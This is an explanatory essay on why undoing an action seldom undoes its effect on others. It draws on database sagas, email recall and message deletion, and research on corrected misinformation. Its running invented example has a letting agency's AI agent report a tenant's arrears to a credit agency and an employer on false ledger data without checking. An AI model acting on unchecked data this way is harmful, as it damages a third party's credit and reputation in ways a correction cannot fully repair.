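# Why undoing an action seldom undoes its effect on other people, and how AI model specifications should count reversibility

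## What does it mean to undo an action, and for whom?

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can take back an action after carrying it out. Software engineers have worked on it for about half a century, because a database has to recover when a job goes wrong. AI agents act through tools, for example by sending messages, making payments or changing files, and their developers now use reversibility to help decide whether an agent may act without asking a person first. They usually judge it from the side of whoever acts. An action that looks fully reversible to the actor can still leave somebody else worse off, for example because an employer read the message or a lender saw the record before the reversal.

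In an invented example, a tenant pays the March rent on time, but the letting agency's bookkeeping software credits the money to another tenant's account. On 1 April the AI agent that handles the agency's arrears finds a month's rent missing from the tenant's ledger. It reports a missed payment to a credit agency. It emails the tenant's employer, whom the tenant had once named as a reference, to mention the arrears and ask whether the tenant still works there. Then it charges a $40 late fee to the tenant's card. On 12 April the tenant complains, an employee finds the March payment, and the letting agency starts undoing everything.

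| What the agent did | What the letting agency can do about it | What has changed for the tenant by 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a missed payment | Ask the credit agency to remove the entry | A lender may have refused an application because of it |
| Emailed the employer | Try to recall the email, then send a correction | A manager has read that the tenant is behind with the rent |
| Charged a late fee | Refund the $40 | Eleven days without the $40, plus any payment that bounced for want of it |

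The letting agency can also move the March rent into the right ledger, which corrects this tenant's account. But if the tenant who was wrongly credited noticed the surplus in April and paid less rent that month, moving the money now puts that tenant into arrears, even though they had no part in the mistake.

### Undo, restoration, compensation and residue

Undoing an action, in the narrow sense, means reversing the sender's own operation by recalling, deleting or refunding. Restoration is more demanding, and means putting the affected person back in the position they would have been in without the action. Compensation means giving them something of value in place of what they lost, such as a week's free rent. Residue is the harm that remains after the best available undo, correction and compensation. The letting agency could complete every step in the middle column of the table, but only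 the step for the fee would come close to restoration.

The sender is whoever acts, which in the example is the letting agency, with an AI agent working for it. The recipient is whoever receives the message, payment, report or record entry. The affected person is the one whose position the action changes. When the agent charges the fee, the tenant is both recipient and affected person, so the refund goes directly to the person harmed. When the agent sends the email, the recipient is a manager at the tenant's workplace, but the person harmed is the tenant, who has no copy of the email and no reason to ask for a correction until somebody mentions it. The correction also goes to the manager, and it helps the tenant only as far as it changes what the manager thinks and does.

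Human rights policy uses an idea close to restoration. In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a guide for companies, the United Nations (2012) grades the severity of a harm partly by how "irremediable" it is, meaning any limits on returning the people affected to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Money counts only to the extent that it can do this, so even a generous payment for something money cannot bring back does not make the harm less irremediable, even if the payment is fair on other grounds.

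That definition uses the person's earlier situation as its baseline, which the tenant's case suggests is a little too low. Suppose the tenant applied for a car loan on 5 April and the lender refused because of the new entry. Removing the entry returns the tenant's credit file to its state in March, but the tenant still lacks the loan they would otherwise have had by now. The better baseline is where the tenant would be today if the agent had done nothing, but it is harder to establish, since nobody can be sure what the lender would have decided.

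In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) says a loss can be irreparable because nothing can bring back the earlier state of affairs, because what can be done is not enough, or perhaps because outsiders can never know whether it is enough. Any damage to the manager's opinion of the tenant may well be a loss of the third kind. The letting agency can ask the manager whether the email made any difference, but it can't check the answer.

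### Real actions and sagas

Computer scientists drew a similar distinction for practical reasons. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) described a transaction as a group of actions that takes a system from one consistent state to another and either happens completely or has no effect. For example, a bank transfer should never debit one account without crediting the other. To guarantee this, the system must be able to reverse a half-finished transfer, and Gray sorted actions by whether the system can reverse them.

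- Unprotected actions need no reversal. Writing to a temporary file is one.
- Protected actions are those the system can reverse, and must reverse if the transaction fails. Ordinary database updates belong here. The system logs the old value and the new value of whatever it changes, and it undoes the change by writing the old value back.
- Real actions are those that nobody can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

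Gray illustrated the difference with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string as he entered the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let Theseus undo his entry, but it could not undo the killing of the Minotaur, which was not a protected object.

Gray's answer for real actions was to wait. The system records them and carries them out only after the rest of the transaction has succeeded. In the tenant's case, this would put the email last, after the work inside the letting agency's own books. That alone probably wouldn't have helped. Waiting protects people when a job breaks off partway, and this one didn't. The ledger balanced, every tool worked, and the agent would have reached the end of its list and sent the email. The job relied on false information, and a delay helps with that only if somebody uses it to check the information, for instance by asking the tenant.

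Once a transaction has committed, or taken final effect, only further transactions can alter what it did. If an employer has underpaid someone, the employer corrects this with another transaction that pays the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction and traced the practice to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter a mistaken entry but annotate it and add a correcting one.

Gray also saw why a late reversal is much harder than an early one. If a second transaction has read the results of the first, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and the second may already have committed. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's results until it is complete. The lender who read the tenant's credit file is in the position of that second transaction, since nothing hid the false entry from it. Davies and Bjork had earlier proposed recording every such dependency,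 so that a correction could reach each transaction that had used the bad value, but Gray reported that Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle had shown that the dependency information grows exponentially. Outside databases, credit agencies do log which lenders have looked at a person's file, so they could at least send those lenders a correction, but nobody keeps a list of the people a manager has talked to.

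Gray acknowledged that the scheme ran into trouble with ordinary cases, such as a customer booking a trip through a travel agent. The agent arranges flights, a car and hotel rooms, each as a finished transaction with another organisation. If the customer cancels, the agent cannot abort those transactions unilaterally and has to run a compensating transaction for each, such as a cancellation. Gray suggested logging the right compensation for every step as it happens. If all else failed, the compensating transaction could be a message asking a human for help.

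*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this into a general method, mainly for speed. A long job that holds database resources delays the short jobs waiting for them. A saga splits the long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, and other people's transactions can run in between. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the steps already done. But other people can see and act on the early steps before anyone knows whether the whole job will finish.

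Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005) formalized sagas in *A trace semantics for long-running transactions*. They wrote each step as a pair, A ÷ A°, where A is the action and A° is the compensation that the programmer supplies for it. If the job fails after A and then B have happened, the system runs B° and then A°. For the tenant, the forward sequence is report, email, fee, so the recovery is to refund the fee, correct the email and withdraw the report. The system can't just restore a saved copy of the earlier state, as a database does, because, as Butler and his colleagues wrote, "the real world cannot be check-pointed". A compensation brings the world back only to an acceptable approximation of how it was.

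The programmer who writes A° decides what is acceptable, and the affected person has no say in it. The proofs then assume that an action followed by its compensation is equivalent to neither having occurred, which leaves out the residue in the tenant's case. Butler and colleagues conceded that this assumption is unrealistic and left it to engineers to keep failures with poor compensations rare.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, distinguishes rollback from compensation. A rollback reverses an action perfectly, leaving no trace of the action or its undoing, while a compensation corrects the error but leaves evidence of it. If a bank sends money out of an account and then sends it back, the balance is the same as before, but the account now has a record of the transfers. This hardly matters for a bank balance, but it may matter a good deal for a credit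 file, which people read for its history.

Developers still use sagas every day, but the compensation does not always run. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it handle a server crash correctly.

### Reversible by whom, for whom, by when and at what cost

The word "reversible" alone leaves out most of what the tenant would want to know, including who can do the reversing. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, an effect is irreversible if that software cannot restore the earlier state alone, as when it sends an email. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into classes by how far someone can undo them, and they also judge from the position of a particular actor. They say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state,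 an actor who can already write that state back without help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. By this standard, the letting agency cannot reverse the false entry in the credit file, because only the credit agency can edit its own files. The credit agency could presumably delete the entry in a minute, which would reverse it if no lender had read it yet.

European law partly answers the question "for whom?" Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must weigh several criteria before it adds a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, so the effect on the person outweighs the existence of a technical fix. The rule covers whole categories of system and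 would not settle an individual dispute between a tenant and a letting agency.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on when someone tries to undo it. In an example from Colombo and Pace, a bookshop can cancel an order while there is still time to stop the shipment. After that, it can only send the customer an apology. Similarly, the email to the employer can be undone only until the manager opens it. The letting agency learned of its mistake on 12 April, and a chance to reverse an action is worth little if it runs out before anyone notices the mistake. This is the reasoning behind what Sunstein calls paying a premium to keep one's options open while new information comes in. Here the premium would have been a day's delay and one message to the tenant.

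Cost is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it matters so much who bears it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much. That seems sensible, but the answer depends on whose costs are counted. In Colombo and Pace's examples of reversing a bank transfer or cancelling a book order, the customer may have to pay a fee. The tenant has to find bank statements, ring the credit agency and explain the problem to a manager. None of that appears in the letting agency's accounts, so a reversal that costs the sender almost nothing can be a heavy burden for the person it is meant to help.

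The agent's three actions differ once the blanks are filled in. The letting agency can refund the fee to the tenant by itself at any time, though the tenant goes without the money until then. It needs the credit agency's help to remove the credit entry, and the removal does not reverse a loan refusal that has already happened. The manager has read the email, and no one can undo that.

The effects that remain after an action is undone are usually in people's memories, in records or in relationships. People remember what they read in a message after it is deleted. Other organisations may copy a record or base decisions on it, and correcting the original does not change those copies or decisions. Relationships can also stay changed. The tenant now works for someone who has heard about the supposed arrears, and rents from an agency that passed on the claim without asking.

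## What do message recall, unsending and deletion actually do?

The agent's email to the tenant's employer could have passed through six states between 1 and 12 April: held by the sender's mail service, delivered to the manager's mailbox, previewed in a notification showing its opening lines on the manager's phone, opened and read, copied or forwarded, and acted on, for example by the manager asking the tenant about money. Mail and messaging companies offer several tools for taking a message back, but which ones still work depends on how far the message has got and who runs the system it has reached.

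### While the sender's service still holds the message

Gmail's "Undo Send" works only in the first state. After someone clicks Send, Gmail waits before sending the email, and clicking Undo during the wait turns it back into a draft. The wait is five seconds by default (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*), and users can lengthen it to 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). The name is a little misleading, because the user cancels an email that hasn't been sent yet. Once it has been sent, Gmail can't recall it (University of Alaska IT department, *Undo Send in Gmail*).

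Gmail's delay is a small version of Gray's rule for cash dispensers, which was to do the irreversible part last. Nobody outside learns anything before Gmail sends the email, so cancelling it has no effect on the recipient or the affected person. But 30 seconds is only long enough to catch mistakes the sender can spot by rereading the email, such as a missing attachment or a wrong address. The letting agency's mistake was in its ledger, so rereading the email would not have revealed it.

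### After delivery to a mailbox

Recalling a delivered email means deleting it from the recipient's mailbox. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organisations, can do this under some conditions. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes the process. When the sender asks Outlook to recall an email, Outlook sends a special recall message, which the mail service intercepts. The service then tries to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox, retrying for up to 24 hours if necessary. The sender gets a report on which deletions worked. The sender can also replace the old email with a new one, which arrives as ordinary mail.

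An older version of recall ran on the recipient's computer, needed Outlook for Windows to be open there, and could remove only unread emails in the inbox. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), which announced the replacement, put the old version's average success rate at about 50% in the text and 40% in a table. The new version also removes emails from subfolders and, unless an administrator turns this off, emails that people have already read. Microsoft put the new version's success rate above 90%, apparently based on several months' use by its own employees. A notice to administrators that the technology site Petri reproduced gave a typical rate above 95% for recipients inside the organisation.

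These figures count deleted copies, so a recall counts as successful even if the recipient read the email an hour before the service removed it. Microsoft lists the ability to remove read emails among the main reasons for the higher rate, so some of the improvement must come from deleting emails that people had already read. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the share of emails recalled before the recipient read them, which would be more useful to an affected person. Under Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), senders can by default recall emails up to 365 days old, and administrators can set the limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years. Few emails stay unread for a year, so the default limit suggests that recall often comes too late.

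The letting agency's recall would probably fail for a simpler reason: the manager works for a different organisation. Until this year, senders could recall email only within their own organisation, a limit Microsoft put down to privacy and legal reasons. Microsoft announced the change in a notice to administrators, *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). ("Tenant" here means a customer organisation.) Since the rollout began in August 2026, a sender can recall email from another organisation's mailboxes if that organisation has turned on the feature, which is off by default, and added the sender's organisation to its approved list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) says the feature will mainly be useful for retrieving confidential information sent to a trusted partner by mistake,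 and notes that a sender can't recall email sent to a Gmail or Proton address.

An employer has no obvious reason to put a local letting agency on its list, and it has a good reason to keep the list short, because every organisation on it can delete messages from the employer's mailboxes. Recipients have an interest in keeping what people send them, so restricting recall between organisations also protects them.

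### Deletion in messaging apps

Deleting a sent message is easier in WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage, because the same company's software runs on both the sender's phone and the recipient's. A sender can delete a message from both phones, within limits that differ considerably between the apps, according to the consumer organisation Which?, Signal's *Delete for everyone* and Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

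| App | Time limit | What the recipient finds in the chat | Where the message can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Two days | "This message was deleted" | On any phone where the deletion fails |
| Signal | 24 hours | A sign that the sender deleted something | In replies that quote it |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A note that the sender unsent a message | On devices with older software, and wherever it went as an ordinary SMS, MMS or RCS text |

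WhatsApp gives senders two days to delete a message, up from seven minutes when the feature launched in 2017 (MacRumors, 2017). WhatsApp warned at the launch that recipients might see a message before its sender deleted it. The longer window allows many more deletions, but presumably most of the additional ones come after the recipient has read the message. Apple's two-minute window is about right for catching typos and wrong recipients, but not much else.

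Apple also lets people edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes of sending it. The correction replaces the mistake, but the chat marks the message as edited, and either person can tap the mark to see the earlier versions.

A message can also have its effect before anybody opens it, because phones show incoming text in notifications. OSXDaily's *How to Unsend a Message in Signal* cautions that a deleted Signal message may still be readable in the iPhone's list of notifications, and Alphr's *How to Delete For All in WhatsApp* explains that Android users who have switched on notification history can look up deleted messages there. "Unread" usually means only that nobody has opened the message, so the tenant's manager could still have read "behind with the rent" on a locked screen.

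The recipient may not learn of the deletion for some time either. *Careless Whisper* (2024), a security study of messaging apps, used custom-built software to send, edit and delete messages on Android and iOS phones, and found that deletions usually didn't alert the recipient. So a phone may notify someone of a false claim but not of its withdrawal, and a person who read only the preview has no prompt to look again.

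### Copies, and what people do with them

Deletion tools act only on the copies they can find. In Exchange Online, recall reaches an email that a mailbox automatically forwards to another mailbox in the same organisation, but not one that a person or an inbox rule forwards. If the manager had forwarded the letting agency's email to the personnel department, a successful recall would have removed it from the manager's inbox but left it with personnel, where it could do more damage.

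People also make copies that no app tracks, such as screenshots, and a backup can preserve a message if it ran before the deletion. In 2019 the researcher Shitesh Sachan found that photos and videos deleted for everyone in WhatsApp groups stayed on the iPhones of recipients who had set the app to save media to their camera roll, The Next Web reported. On Android the same deletion also removed the saved files, so an Android user could easily expect the same to happen on an iPhone. WhatsApp did not regard this as a privacy or security flaw, and its spokesperson said there was "no guarantee" of permanent deletion, according to Bitdefender.

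Public posts spread further, since some services collect posts because they were deleted. Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, list Politwoops, which keeps deleted posts from Twitter, and similar collections for Reddit, Stack Overflow and YouTube. They also describe a French Twitter account that republished deleted posts by ordinary users as well as public figures.

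A copy kept under a legal hold can help the person affected by a recalled email. The hold preserves a mailbox's contents as possible evidence, so the email still turns up in a legal search. Without a hold, recall can destroy the only proof of what the sender wrote. If the letting agency and the employer belonged to the same group of companies and shared a mail system, the recall would probably succeed, protecting the sender but leaving the tenant somewhat worse off than before. The manager would still remember that the tenant owed rent, and the tenant would have no text to show when asking for a correction or complaining about the agency.

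None of these tools can reverse a decision the manager has already made because of the email, such as passing the tenant over for a job that involves handling cash.

### How recipients interpret a deletion

Exchange Online's new recall at first deleted emails without telling the recipient. Some people who had read an email were puzzled to find it missing, and in 2024 Microsoft let administrators turn on a notice to recipients, either for every recall or only for emails they had read. The notice is off by default, and Microsoft acknowledged that senders often prefer discretion. A notice also reveals that there was something to see. A writer at CodeTwo, which sells email software, said that each recall notice from the older version made them curious about the email.

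Survey evidence points the same way as that one person's anecdote. *Oops* (Warner, Lascau and colleagues, 2021) reports three surveys on deletion in mobile messaging apps, which asked 401 people about the feature in general, 70 about a time they had used it to repair a mistake, and 68 about a message that someone else had recently deleted. Most people knew of the feature but seldom used it, and those who did mainly wanted to avoid confusing the other person. But recipients noticed that a message was missing, which could make them curious, and they made up explanations for what it had said. Senders worried that these explanations would be unflattering, but their worry doesn't establish that recipients usually thought worse of them.

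Minaei and colleagues come closer to measuring suspicion. In their survey of 191 people in Europe and the United States, 82% had deleted at least one social media post, and 51% agreed that a deletion indicates that the post was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. People seem to read more into other people's deletions than they would want others to read into their own. The reason they most often gave for deleting their own posts was that time had made them irrelevant, and about a quarter of the deletions they reported came within two minutes of posting, when fixing a typo is a likely motive.

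Participants reported mostly mild consequences. Of the 191, 54 knew that somebody had noticed a deletion of theirs, and nine said that this had led to discomfort. Participants minded more about companies and governments noticing than about friends, family or coworkers. These answers make it hard to assume that a deletion is neutral, but they are about social media in general, and neither survey dealt with work email, so we can't tell from them how much suspicion a recalled message from a letting agency would cause.

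Designers have tried to make deletions less conspicuous. Snapchat and Instagram Stories delete posts after a set period whatever they contain, so no single deletion stands out. Minaei and colleagues also describe a scheme that temporarily hides posts nobody has deleted, so an onlooker can't tell whether a missing post has been deleted. They describe another that deletes several harmless posts, supplied by volunteers, alongside each damaging one. All three help against someone who is watching for deletions, but not against someone who read the post while it was up.

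In the surveys, unlike in the tenant's case, the person who deletes a message is also the person whose reputation is at stake. If the email vanished from the manager's inbox, the manager might guess that the letting agency had got its facts wrong. But the manager might instead guess that the tenant had complained about a true but private matter being passed on, and would then have no reason to doubt the accusation.

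Only the delay before delivery prevents the effect itself. Every later tool removes a copy of the message. This protects the affected person only if nobody has read or copied it, and the sender often can't find out whether anyone has. By 12 April, the letting agency would help the tenant more by writing to the manager that the rent was paid on time and the mistake was the agency's than by deleting the first email. Even then, the manager may still partly believe that email.

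## Why does a correction not remove what a reader has learned?

A correction adds to what a reader knows but doesn't remove anything. After reading one, the tenant's manager knows that the letting agency reported arrears and that it now says there were none. The correction helps the tenant because the first email was false, and the manager now has a reason to drop the claim. Experiments suggest that people in this position give up much of their belief in the claim, but often not all of it. If the tenant really had been a month behind, the agency could have apologised for telling the employer, but it couldn't have corrected the email, because the email would have contained no mistake.

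A false claim can keep influencing people after someone withdraws it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they have mostly studied it with invented stories, which let them control who reads what.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known story is about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert adapted it in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) to find out when the false claim influences people. They had 64 University of Michigan students, in three groups, read 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, without turning back.

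- The control group read in the fifth message that a storage closet was empty, and no later message contradicted this.
- The immediate-correction group read in the fifth message that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. The sixth message told them that this was wrong and that the closet was empty.
- The delayed-correction group read the same false claim, but the correction came only in the twelfth message.

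The messages also described features of the fire that paint and gas would explain well. Afterwards, the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, and ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two checked whether the students had noticed a correction.

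| Average per student | Control | Corrected at once | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of paint or gas as if they had been there | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Answers that fit a story of carelessness | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The control group's figures are above zero because some people think of paint or carelessness without prompting. The other two groups' figures were well above the control group's, even though both groups had learned that the closet was empty. Forgetting doesn't explain this. Everyone in the delayed group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and leaving out the students who didn't recall it didn't change the pattern.

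Johnson and Seifert tested the idea that people draw conclusions from a false claim while they still believe it and later fail to track them all down. If that were the whole problem, students who got the correction at once should have done better, since they had almost no time to draw conclusions, but they did not. Students seem to have gone back to the paint and gas after learning that there was none, perhaps because they needed a cause for the explosions.

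The tenant could face the same problem. Even if the letting agency had corrected its email within the hour, the manager might notice in May that the tenant has asked for an advance on wages and think the supposed arrears explain the request.

Johnson and Seifert published a fuller set of experiments in 1994, and many later studies copied their design. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the first of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which relied on the false claim. People who had read the claim and its correction gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60. People who had never read the claim gave them 15.8, close to the 15 an even split would give.

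The gap between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 found in the 1994 experiment. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

Connor Desai and Reimers made an earlier attempt in 2019, but their result was harder to interpret. Their control group read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. This group mentioned paint and gas as often as the people who had read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the denial alone might have given people the idea. Laurent and colleagues replied that the result could equally mean that the correction had worked completely. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, the letting agency should send its correction only to people who saw the first email, since anyone else would be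 hearing about the arrears for the first time.

### Why the claim survives its correction

Researchers have two main explanations, which Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, set against each other.

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap. Readers build a mental account of what happened, and in the warehouse story the paint and gas are the cause. Without them, the fierce fire is unexplained. People find it hard to remove the cause, and may be reluctant to, because an incomplete account is uncomfortable. So they keep some of the false claim and rely on it in their judgments. This fits the finding that corrections work better when they offer another cause, such as arson, although some of the false claim's influence often remains.

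The other explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction but later fail to retrieve the correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling that it was false takes effort. This fits findings that the effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the correction less well. It is also compatible with the near-perfect recall in Johnson and Seifert's experiment, because a student who can recall the correction when asked about it may still not think of it when asked why the fire was so intense.

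Hey and colleagues tested the two with 435 people, who read an invented news report containing a claim and its later retraction. The claim came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and so did the retraction. Half of the participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and the other half learned it just afterwards, still well before they had to make any judgments.

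If corrections fail because of a problem with retrieval, learning about the sources late should still help people, because they have that information when they judge. But it made no detectable difference. Among people who knew the sources in advance, a credible source for the original claim made it harder to dislodge, and a credible source for the retraction weakened the claim by about the same amount. Hey and colleagues also asked participants partway through how they understood the event. Their answers accounted for all of the effect of the original source's credibility, but only part of the effect of the retraction's.

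This is good evidence that much of the influence happens while people are reading. It doesn't rule out a role for retrieval, since both explanations could be true. The questions about understanding also overlapped somewhat with the final judgments they were meant to predict.

Under either explanation, the tenant is at a disadvantage from the start, because the manager presumably saw who sent the email before reading it, and a letting agency is a credible source on whether someone has paid the rent.

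### How much of the belief remains

Researchers can compare people who read both a claim and its correction with people who read only the claim, which shows how much the correction achieved. They can also compare the first group with people who never read the claim, which shows how much of the claim's influence remains. These two measures of a correction's success are easy to confuse, but the second matters more to an affected person, because restoration requires a return to the situation in which nobody had sent the email.

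Corrections do fairly well on the first measure. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of .35 between correction and reduced belief, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. But the correlation was .48 for claims that researchers made up and only .14 for claims already circulating in the real world, so laboratory studies probably overstate how well corrections work. The manager's case does resemble the made-up claims in one respect, because few people have strong prior views about whether a particular colleague paid the rent in March.

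On the second measure, the average remaining effect is small, much less than either warehouse experiment would suggest. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that correction did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining effect was a correlation of −.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant.

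Whether corrections work on false claims about science is more disputed. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, re-examined a meta-analysis whose abstract reported that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The meta-analysis had averaged two measures, counting what corrections achieved as positive and what they failed to achieve as negative. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. Simmons separated the measures and found that corrections had shifted belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while the false claims still had an influence of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had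 published the meta-analysis.

In their *Reply to* that article, Chan and Albarracin (2025), who had carried out the meta-analysis, defended the averaging. They defined a score of zero to mean that as much of the false belief persisted as the correction removed, not that corrections do nothing. They also combined the measures because only 28% of the experiments reported both, so using either one alone would have discarded a lot of data. The published results for the two measures also looked skewed in opposite directions, and combining them made the results more symmetrical. Researchers who study corrections may be leaving failures unpublished, while those who study persistence may be leaving out cases where little of the false belief persisted.

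That last point is a good reason to be cautious about both measures, but the combined figure still isn't a useful answer to either question. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Chan and Albarracin put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39, close to Simmons's figure. Simmons also advised readers not to cite any of these averages, because the studies differ too much. That seems right for the tenant too. The averages are evidence that corrections usually help but often leave some of the original claim's effect, but nobody could use them to predict what one manager will think.

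Researchers used to worry about a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief. They have mostly failed to reproduce it, and it appears to be rare. So fear of a backfire isn't a good reason for the letting agency to keep quiet.

### False claims about a person

People may keep blaming the paint and gas for the warehouse fire after a correction because the fire still needs a cause. An accusation against a person often doesn't explain any particular event, so people might give it up more easily.

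Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. Depending on the experiment, one statement accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog hard in the head, or cutting down his neighbours' chestnut tree while they were out. Another statement fitted the accusation, such as a trip to the vet to treat the dog's head injury. Some participants then read a plain retraction, some did not, and a control group read a harmless statement in place of the accusation. Everyone rated how likable John was and answered questions about him.

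Without a retraction, the accusation damaged John's reputation in all three experiments. With one, the researchers found no reliable difference from the control group for the affair or the tree, but some damage remained for the dog. The accusation about the dog lowered John's likability by 1.51 on the researchers' measure without a retraction and by 0.31, about a fifth as much, with one. Pooling the three experiments did not settle whether retracted accusations generally leave some damage. The researchers could not rule out a small effect, and they suggest that the true effect may be too small for studies of the usual size to detect reliably.

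The earlier studies that Mickelberg and colleagues review are just as mixed. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then read a retraction, and judged him as if they had never read the claim. Thorson found that a corrected allegation about campaign donations still hurt a political candidate, but only among people who supported the other party. Some of the same researchers had also found that a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression went on affecting judgments of a person after a clear retraction. The damage may tend to last when a claim matches what people already believe, as may have happened in these last two cases with beliefs about politicians on the other side and about mental illness.

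If that is the explanation, the tenant's prospects depend heavily on what the manager already thought of them. A manager who has always thought the tenant reliable may drop the claim entirely, but one who already suspected the tenant of being careless with money may not, and the tenant can't find out which kind of manager they have. Participants in the experiments could also discard the accusation more easily than a manager could at work, because they read the retraction a few statements after the accusation, answered within minutes and had no decision to make about John.

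### Which corrections work best

The most consistent advice is to explain what really happened. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, recommends pairing a refutation with an alternative explanation, because people are often unwilling to give up a false account without a replacement. In line with this advice, the largest effect Walter and Murphy reported (.55) was for corrections that appealed to coherence. They also found a larger effect for rebuttals after the fact (.38) than for warnings beforehand (.16).

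Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from whoever made the false claim, so the letting agency should write to the manager itself instead of leaving the tenant to explain. They also found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Credibility and delay both count against the tenant here, because the agency is a credible source and took eleven days to correct its claim.

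Johnson and Seifert's students did no better with an immediate correction than with a delayed one. That seems to conflict with this finding about delay, but their delay was six messages in a single sitting, which is little evidence about a delay of eleven days. Delay also gives the manager longer to act on the claim, whatever it does to belief.

The layout of a correction appears to matter less. Some advisers recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the facts. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments, with 1,046 people in total, that compared it with an ordinary refutation, which gives the false claim first and then the facts. Both were highly effective, and the sandwich was no better. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion after four experiments in *Correction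 format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

A correction seems to last longer when it includes both the false claim and the true one. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections that showed both headlines produced the most durable drop in false belief, largely because people were better at recognising later that they had seen a correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders also made the effects last longer. Very short corrections do less. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) found that corrections between social media users in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom had small effects, and found little sign that adding a link to a fact-check helped.

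In the tenant's case, a good correction would mention the letting agency's email of 1 April and explain that the agency's software had credited the March rent to the wrong account. The manager would then have an explanation for that email other than the tenant paying late. The agency should also give the tenant a copy of the correction to show the manager if the subject comes up again a year later.

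### When the information is true

None of this advice helps when the sender has disclosed something true. Suppose the tenant has an AI agent ask three lawyers for quotes. The agent emails all three in one thread, so each lawyer learns who the other two are and that the tenant is comparing prices. Because this information is accurate, no later message from the tenant will give the lawyers a reason to stop believing it.

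The tenant could ask them to ignore it. Courts make the same request when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. Johnson and Seifert cite a 1983 study of this by Carretta and Moreland, in which people remembered the instruction when asked directly, but the evidence still influenced their judgments, compared with people who had never heard it. They also cite Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), who found that information still affected participants' judgments of how well someone had done at a social task after they had been told to disregard it. Psychologists call this wider tendency belief perseverance.

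Warning people in advance helps somewhat. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who had first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect relied less on information that later proved wrong, but they still relied on it to some extent. The warning has to come before the disclosure, though, and a sender who foresaw the disclosure could avoid making it.

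A request to ignore something true is probably harder to follow than a correction, because people judge more accurately when they drop a claim they have learned is false. A lawyer who ignores the other two names gives up accurate, useful information as a favour to the tenant. Even a lawyer who sincerely agrees to ignore the names can't easily work out what fee they would have quoted without seeing them.

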